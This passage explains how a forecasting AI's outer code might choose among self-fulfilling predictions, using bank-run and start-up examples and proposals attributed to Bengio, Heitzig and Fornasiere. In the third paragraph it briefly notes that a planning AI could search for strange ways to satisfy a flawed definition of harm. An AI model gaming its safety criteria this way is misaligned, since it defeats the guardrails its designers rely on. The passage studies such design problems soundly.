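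### Who chooses among forecasts that would come true

Before releasing a forecast, the outer code checks that it is a fixed point, meaning that the predictor would still give it once people had heard it. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all pass. The predictor's task is only to answer these hypothetical questions correctly, so the code has to choose one of the three. Bengio and colleagues require the code to use explicit criteria that people can audit. If no forecast passes, the code can release one that comes close.

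One criterion they allow is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. This would pick 10% for the bank, provided that the designers had listed a bank run as a harm. Heitzig describes a start-up founder who asks how likely the company is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate once announced. If the designers had defined harm as investors losing more than $1 million, a 10% forecast would rule it out, because nobody would invest that much. After a 90% forecast, investors would put in $5 million and have a 10% chance of losing it. The code would therefore announce 10%, and the company would probably fail. The code would have followed its criterion exactly, but the criterion didn't count harm to the founder and the staff.

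Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm good enough to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think they need one that good, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis depend on it. In the founder's case, the code also chooses among only three forecasts, which leaves less room to exploit a bad definition than a machine would have if it planned its own actions and could search for strange ways to satisfy that definition. This difference would shrink if the outer code generated many plans and used the predictor to rank them.

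Designers could avoid defining harm by choosing a rule that ignores consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the newspaper would announce a 60% chance of a bank run rather than 10%, making a run six times as likely.

Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of forecasts. Whichever part of the set people adopt and act on, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and the set may contain only probabilities that can arise this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the system would have no choice to make. In the simplest case, the set is a range between the probability if the system gives no answer and the forecast reached by asking repeatedly, each time accounting for the reaction to the last answer. If the start-up would have a 40% chance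 of success without an answer, repeated asking would lower the forecast to 10%, and the system would report "10% to 40%".

That range leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, which would also come true. A wider version of the rule includes them and gives "10% to 90%". Heitzig treats the choice between the two versions as a real decision for the designers. Investors who heard "10% to 90%" would still have to decide how much to invest, and the company's chances would depend partly on their decision.
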